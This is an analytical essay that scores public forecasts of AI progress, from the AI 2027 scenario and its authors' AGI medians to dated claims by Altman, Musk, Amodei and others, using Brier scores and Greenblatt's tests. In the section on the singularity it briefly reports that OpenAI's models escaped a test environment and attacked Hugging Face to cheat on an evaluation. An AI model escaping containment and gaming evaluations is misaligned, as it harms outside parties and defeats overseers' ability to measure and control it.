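*AI 2027* was clearly wrong about China in mid-2026. In the scenario, the Chinese government has by then merged the country's AI projects and is directing most new chips to one site, but the authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public opinion. They had expected AI to become a more prominent concern, but the survey they chose showed no increase. Their revenue forecast was too low. The scenario gave the leading company $55 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65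 billion, source says* (2026) reported a higher figure for Anthropic by the end of July.

In an independent tracker of 53 of the scenario's predictions, 14 were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The tracker's author says that most of the predictions about AI's capabilities are running late, which is hard to reconcile with only four being marked as behind unless many of the late ones count as "emerging". He also found that risks had tended to arrive early. For example, Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of unknown security flaws about a year before Agent-2 acquired similar hacking skills in the story.

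### Turning a pace into a date

To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the time between publication and the event. In August 2026 they applied this to the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. It is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder, and they placed it at the start of 2027 in the story. With publication at 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, a pace of 75% gives

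2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.75 = 2027.58

or about the end of July 2027. The range of 70% to 90% gives dates from March to October 2027. If we start from the story's date for the superhuman coder, March 2027, a pace of 75% gives November.

This calculation assumes that the gap between the scenario and reality stays proportionally the same. In February, the authors calculated that a pace of 65% implied that the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They then shifted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly in future. The August date of mid-2027 includes no such correction, and Kokotajlo gave it little weight, moving his forecast one month earlier in response.

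### The authors' medians since 2018

In January 2026 the authors published a history of their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
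| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's early entries are reconstructions. For 2018, the authors guessed a median from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040. His November 2020 entry was about a "point of no return", and one in 2023 was about automating 99% of fully remote jobs, so some of the changes between entries may have occurred because he was forecasting different events.

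After January the forecasts moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within three months Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the authors said their dates had become slightly earlier still.

The passage of time without AGI explains very little of how much later Kokotajlo's forecast became in 2025. If he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving between April 2025 and January 2026, its failure to arrive should have moved his median to the date by which he had earlier given it a 52.5% chance of arriving. That date was probably only a few months later, but he moved his median by two and a half years.

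The authors give reasons for their recent changes. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 after correcting errors in the model and seeing the results of METR's trial, then to 2035 after early results from a new model. The change in early 2026 followed faster growth in METR's time horizons. Much of the delay in 2025 came from repairing a model, and only some of it from news about AI. A reader who saw the dates pushed back could easily have concluded that AI progress had slowed.

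The older, larger changes are harder to check. The history gives no reason for Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030 within a single year. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2038 and then to 2035, though the move to 2035 was partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. From 2021 to April 2025, Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row, which suggests that he had been reacting too little to each piece of news. Since then, both men have moved their dates in both directions, as forecasters who take full account of the news should expect to do.

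### Three methods with one answer

By August 2026 the authors gave the most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They had previously relied mainly on time horizons, but they weren't sure what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

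5 × log₂ 19 = 21

months and gives a date around May 2028. If the true uplift in August 2026 was only 1.2, the top of the range that METR had found in a study, the same calculation gives May 2029. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average uplift of 4, but people who work at an AI company may overestimate how much its products help them.

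One reader objected that a speed-up doesn't show that AI can work alone. An engineer who works twenty times faster with AI may still be doing essential work, so the company couldn't lay her off. In their fuller model, the authors address this by estimating how many coding tasks AI can do, but that estimate also relies on their judgment.

They made a third forecast from the revenue of AI companies, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident, and that he had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. The authors acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before settling on his inputs. If the same few people choose the inputs for all three methods, agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than agreement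 between three separate teams would be.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the August forecast, estimated a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, figures that others can score. He had lowered them from the model's 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought were too confident.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

All the August forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, for instance without governments slowing it down. The authors admit that they hadn't been clear about this before. Their earlier documents implied that they had allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. So if an earlier forecast misses its date because of a political slowdown, a scorer can't tell whether to count it as wrong.

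The condition was already in doubt when they stated it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

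These pauses make the forecasts easier to confirm than to refute. Suppose a forecaster says that the automated coder will probably arrive by mid-2028 if nothing slows development down. If it arrives by then despite the pauses, it would presumably have arrived without them too, so she was right. If it doesn't, she can say that the condition wasn't met. Almost any forecaster will look good if a scorer counts the successes and excuses the failures.

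A forecaster could extend the deadline by the length of any pauses, so that a few weeks of delay wouldn't excuse a forecast that was wrong by two years. But the forecaster would need to say beforehand whose pauses count, since one company may stop while its rivals carry on, and how to treat a company that keeps training but does so more cautiously.

She could also publish an unconditional forecast alongside the conditional one. For example, she might give the automated coder a 50% chance by mid-2028 if nothing slows development down and 20% if something does, and put the chance of a slowdown at 40%. Her overall probability is then

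0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

Anyone could score an unconditional forecast in July 2028, whatever governments and companies had done in the meantime. The authors published only the conditional forecast because they thought it more informative than an attempt to predict how much people will slow AI down. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to call for a slowdown, but a school or pension fund planning for 2028 needs the unconditional figure.

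## Statements by AI companies and their leaders

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their medians, so readers can see when they change their minds and by how much. AI company leaders seldom give a median or a probability, though investors and governments pay much more attention to these leaders' dates. Some of the leaders' statements don't describe an observable event. Others name a number of months and a percentage, but people still disagree about whether they came true.

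### Has the singularity already begun?

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Thirteen months later he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." As Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Elon Musk posted the same opinion on X. OpenAI's models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

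Altman's claim is about the present, which should make it easier to check than a forecast, but people define the singularity differently. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. In Vinge's sense, greater-than-human intelligence would have to be driving progress. Altman requires none of this and expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with each new wonder soon becoming routine, so an uneventful year fits his claim about as well as a dramatic one.

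The same essay contains two dated forecasts. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can "figure out novel insights". On most readings this was correct, since AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics in the summer of 2026. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. Robots could already weld cars and vacuum floors when he wrote this, so he presumably meant more capable robots, but he didn't specify what they would be able to do.

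### "A few thousand days"

Altman's best-known forecast is slightly easier to check. In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024). He added that it might take longer.

Going by Wark's survey, "few" can mean anything from two to five, which gives these dates:

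| Days after the essay | Date |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 March 2030 |
| 3,000 | 10 December 2032 |
| 4,000 | 6 September 2035 |
| 5,000 | 2 June 2038 |

The dates span more than eight years. "Between five and fourteen years" would have been the same forecast, but it sounds further away and less exact. Nobody will be able to score Altman's forecast as wrong even in June 2038, because he called the event possible and allowed for a delay.

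### Claims with a deadline

In 2024 Musk said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The LessWrong forum user jessicata, who collects AI predictions every year and grades those whose dates have passed, rated this "mostly false", though she found it hard to judge because AI is far better at some things than at others. In 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

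That second deadline is 31 December 2026. "For sure" amounts to a probability of 100%, so if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, the forecast's Brier score will be 1, the worst possible. Musk defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He must have meant "at everything", because computers are already better than any human at chess.

jessicata also lists these forecasts from 2025:

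| Speaker | Predicted event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI can act over "infinitely long time horizons" | End of 2026 | None given |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | AI writes most of the code for certain Meta projects | 12 to 18 months | "I would guess" |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic | AI can work alone for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | None given |
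| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Someone develops AGI | End of the presidential term, January 2029 | "Probably" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | AGI | Three years | 50% |

Schrittwieser seems to have been right, since METR's 50% time horizons had already passed eight hours by his deadline. No test can run long enough to confirm Suleyman's claim as he worded it. Legg is the only one who gave a probability, but his 50% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not it comes true.

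### OpenAI grades its research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying of such dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". It was unclear to what extent the dates were forecasts rather than ambitions.

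On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It described the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that over half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. This doesn't contradict the announcement, because human interns need help too, but whether OpenAI met its goal depends on how it defines an intern. OpenAI missed the goal if an intern has to finish most tasks of a few hours unaided, and met it on time if an intern may ask for help whenever she gets stuck.

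OpenAI chose the goal, built the system, took the measurements and announced the result. It may have been careful and honest at every step, but outsiders can't repeat the measurements. For its March 2028 goal, OpenAI could publish a set of research tasks and a pass mark in advance, and let another organisation run the test.

### Anthropic's forecast in four wordings

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, knows of no AI company except Anthropic that has an official date for AGI. Anthropic calls it "powerful AI", meaning AI that at least matches Nobel prize winners in most disciplines and can reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. Powerful AI can also use every digital interface a person can, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

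Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have worded the forecast in several ways. Amodei first stated it in an essay in October 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House (Anthropic, 2025) and published a summary of them on its website.

| Where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | None |
| Recommendations | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
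| Recommendations | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Website summary | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |

The first two give only the earliest plausible date, so a late arrival can't refute them. The website summary attributes its forecast to Amodei's essay, but he also wrote there that powerful AI could take much longer.

Greenblatt therefore couldn't tell what probability Anthropic had in mind. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "could" suggests perhaps 25%. He read "will be built during this Administration" as about 80% by January 2029, which is compatible with either figure for early 2027. He settled on 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, the Brier score will be 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, 0.06 for one of 25%, and 0.64 for one of 80%.

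Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. In January 2026 Amodei published another essay, which Fortune (2026) summarised as predicting AI as capable as all humans within two years. If he meant what he had earlier called "powerful AI", his forecast now runs to January 2028.

### How Greenblatt made it testable

In November 2025 Greenblatt worked out what AI would be able to do if it fitted Anthropic's description. He arrived at three abilities:

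- AI could do all or virtually all of the work of AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do virtually all the research work that people at a given company or laboratory can do remotely.
- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". He thought the first test was the most useful because employees of AI companies should find it fairly easy to judge. The other two could take longer to settle, since a system needs time to learn the details of each job.

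These tests may demand more than Anthropic intended. A commenter on LessWrong argued that the company was promising only AI that can do the work a Nobel prize winner does in hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas Nobel-winning discoveries take years. Greenblatt himself raised a similar possibility, that an AI could match any one person at a large company without being able to replace them all, because they think differently. He rejected this reading because Anthropic also describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and a country should be able to run a research department.

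### Why he gave it 6%

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, though he thought it more likely than not within ten years. His main reason was that powerful AI by early 2027 would require much faster progress than existing trends. On METR's tasks, the trend pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. A system like that would still fail at a lot of ordinary engineering work.

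He expected further delays after that. METR's tasks are tidier than the work inside an AI company, and METR compares AI with good engineers, not the best ones. The last few skills that AI lacks may also be the hardest to train. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall AI progress might speed up by only about 70%, because research also depends on computing power and good ideas. He thought one to four years could pass between automating engineering and building powerful AI.

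The counterargument he found most persuasive was that in eighteen months AI had gone from barely able to do software engineering on its own to fairly good at it, so another eighteen might be enough to automate it. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not.

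Suppose Anthropic's forecast meant a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive in time. Greenblatt put the chance at 6%. If it doesn't arrive in time, the evidence favours Greenblatt by a little under two to one, because he gave that outcome a 94% chance and Anthropic gave it 50%. If it does, the evidence favours Anthropic by more than eight to one. A miss would therefore be only weak evidence against Anthropic's judgment, unless the company meant 80% or more.

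### The milestones for 2026

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, and Anthropic had published almost no forecasts for the months in between. He therefore built his own timeline from the AI 2027 scenario, in which something like powerful AI exists in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 had reached the scenario's level for June 2025, which is 27 months before that point. If Anthropic's forecast meant March 2027, 17 months remained, so he compressed the rest of the scenario into about 60% of the time.

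For comparison with reality, he suggested halving METR's 50% time horizons to estimate the length of tasks that AI can do inside an AI company.

| Date | Milestone if Anthropic is right | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI usually completes day-long tasks, and engineers work 1.8 times as fast | Roughly met on task length: METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, halved, is a working day |
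| June 2026 | Two-week tasks, almost 3 times as fast | Unclear: too long for METR's tasks to measure, and estimates of the speed-up conflict |
| September 2026 | Tasks of many months, 5 times as fast | Apparently missed, at least at OpenAI, where people still stepped in on many tasks of a few hours |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | Not yet due |
| February 2027 | AI fully automates AI research | Not yet due |

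Greenblatt had expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. METR published its estimate in May, so AI matched his extrapolation of the trend about seven months early. Each milestone on the faster timeline is much harder than the last, so this early match doesn't put AI on course to become powerful AI by March 2027. The halving is a guess, and Greenblatt later said the gap looked more like a factor of two or three. A factor of three would reduce 16 hours to just over five.

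The estimates of the speed-up are further apart. METR's estimate in its study was at most 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff estimated fourfold. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an essay in which Greenblatt says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the fourfold figure were real. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, warns that people rarely give calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

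In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reported that he had underestimated AI on software projects where it can easily test its own work. He had expected the 50% time horizon on these projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now looked about twenty times as long. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In his own trials, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large projects. On his faster timeline, AI would not reliably complete huge projects of this kind until October or November 2026.

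AI makes steady progress on such projects because it can write tests, see what fails and try again, but AI research involves more judgment, and its experiments are expensive to repeat. So he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Since his version of powerful AI includes that ability, his probability for early 2027 must be lower.

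Anthropic's figures are more favourable to its forecast. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. If the share was 1% in February, the odds rose from 1:99 to 26:74, a 35-fold increase in six months. Another 35-fold increase in the odds would bring the share to about 92% in February 2027, when Greenblatt's timeline requires full automation.

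That calculation fits a curve to two points, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The 26% includes work that Claude leads under human supervision, so even 100% wouldn't pass Greenblatt's first test, which allows almost no human help. Outsiders can still use the figure to track progress before July 2027, especially if Anthropic keeps the definition fixed and lets someone else check the ratings.

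### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Amodei said in an interview that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The first forecast has a number and a deadline, September 2025, but it is hard to check because Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

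Several people checked the prediction around its deadline. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave it an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* relied on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees.

| Which code | Share written by AI, autumn 2025 | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | About 40% | Claude, citing industry surveys |
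| Code that goes into production, everywhere | 20% to 25% | Claude, citing industry surveys |
| Code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase | About 50% | Greenblatt |
| The same, for a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Greenblatt |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Greenblatt |

Claude's figures are a chatbot's summary of surveys, and Greenblatt's are informed guesses, but the forecast still failed under the interpretations most people would choose. Greenblatt thought it was charitable to judge the forecast by Anthropic alone. A LessWrong commenter wasn't sure it was, because companies doing routine programming might use AI for more of their code than a company inventing something new.

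Amodei did not concede that his prediction had missed. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the "absolutely true" remark without this qualification.

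The share of code written by AI kept rising after the deadline. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. But he was one engineer, and an unusually keen user of the product. For May 2026, fourteen months after the interview, Anthropic was still not claiming 90%. It said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged that month.

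Still, according to the same document, Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025. Anyone who expected it to stay there was much further off than Amodei. Greenblatt interpreted "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42. In October 2025, he guessed that the forecast would take nine to fifteen months to come true. That range ended in June 2026, so he may also have been slightly too optimistic.

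Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much AI had helped. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day, then asks AI for another 900 lines of charts and tools that she would never have bothered to make. AI now writes 90% of her code, but her original work goes no faster. Anthropic's employees reported in autumn 2025 that Claude sped them up by 20% to 40%, when it was probably writing about half of their merged code.

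### Do near dates serve the people who give them?

When Altman published his forecast of "a few thousand days", OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion. VentureBeat reported that the timing led some people to suspect he was promoting the funding round, and TechSpot made the same connection. The timing is weak evidence by itself, because a company that often raises money will publish many of its forecasts near a funding round. But investors would have less reason to pay for expensive computing if superintelligence were fifty years away.

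A company may forecast a near date to influence policy as well as to raise money. Anthropic put its forecast in a document that asked the US government for tighter export controls on chips, more testing of AI models and 50 gigawatts of new power. All of these seem more urgent if powerful AI is two years away. People who are sincerely worried about AI also want to influence policy, so a near date doesn't show that the speaker cares mostly about money.

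A company leader's commercial motive is a reason to give a statement less weight, but it doesn't make the statement false. Suppose a reader gives AGI within two years a 10% chance. She thinks a company leader would publicly predict it 90% of the time if it were coming and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the prediction multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises her probability to about 14%. If she thinks the leader would be equally likely to predict it in either case, she should stay at 10% and not go lower just because the leader has a commercial motive.

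Company leaders can reply that they see systems months before anyone else. This should help them most with short-range forecasts about their own companies, but Amodei made such a forecast about code, and his date was too early. Seeing an unreleased model is probably less useful for forecasts of superintelligence in the 2030s. However, Schrittwieser's forecast of day-long tasks was good, and Fortune considers Amodei largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, though less so about their effects.

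They can also point out that doubters make mistakes. In 2023 jessicata predicted that by 2025 AI would probably still fail at some simple word puzzle similar to one she had devised. She later judged this prediction wrong and said she had underestimated the progress of language models. Greenblatt, who doubted Anthropic's date, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at large software projects. But of the eleven predictions about 2025 that jessicata graded, eight overestimated AI and only hers underestimated it. One of the other two was Gary Marcus's correct forecast that no single system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks. Jessicata warns that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-range predictions, so her sample overrepresents them.

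Companies also have a reason to judge their own forecasts leniently. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that his forecast was wrong than by the error itself, because Anthropic's plans for reducing the risks of AI depend partly on people trusting what it says about its systems. He trusts the company's formal safety documents, where more people check the claims, more than its chief executive's remarks in interviews. He also worried that criticism like his would discourage leaders from making specific forecasts, and promised to make a point of praising those who do. Amodei has had to answer for "three to six months" ever since he said it, whereas nobody will be able to show that Altman's "a few thousand days" was wrong until at least 2030.
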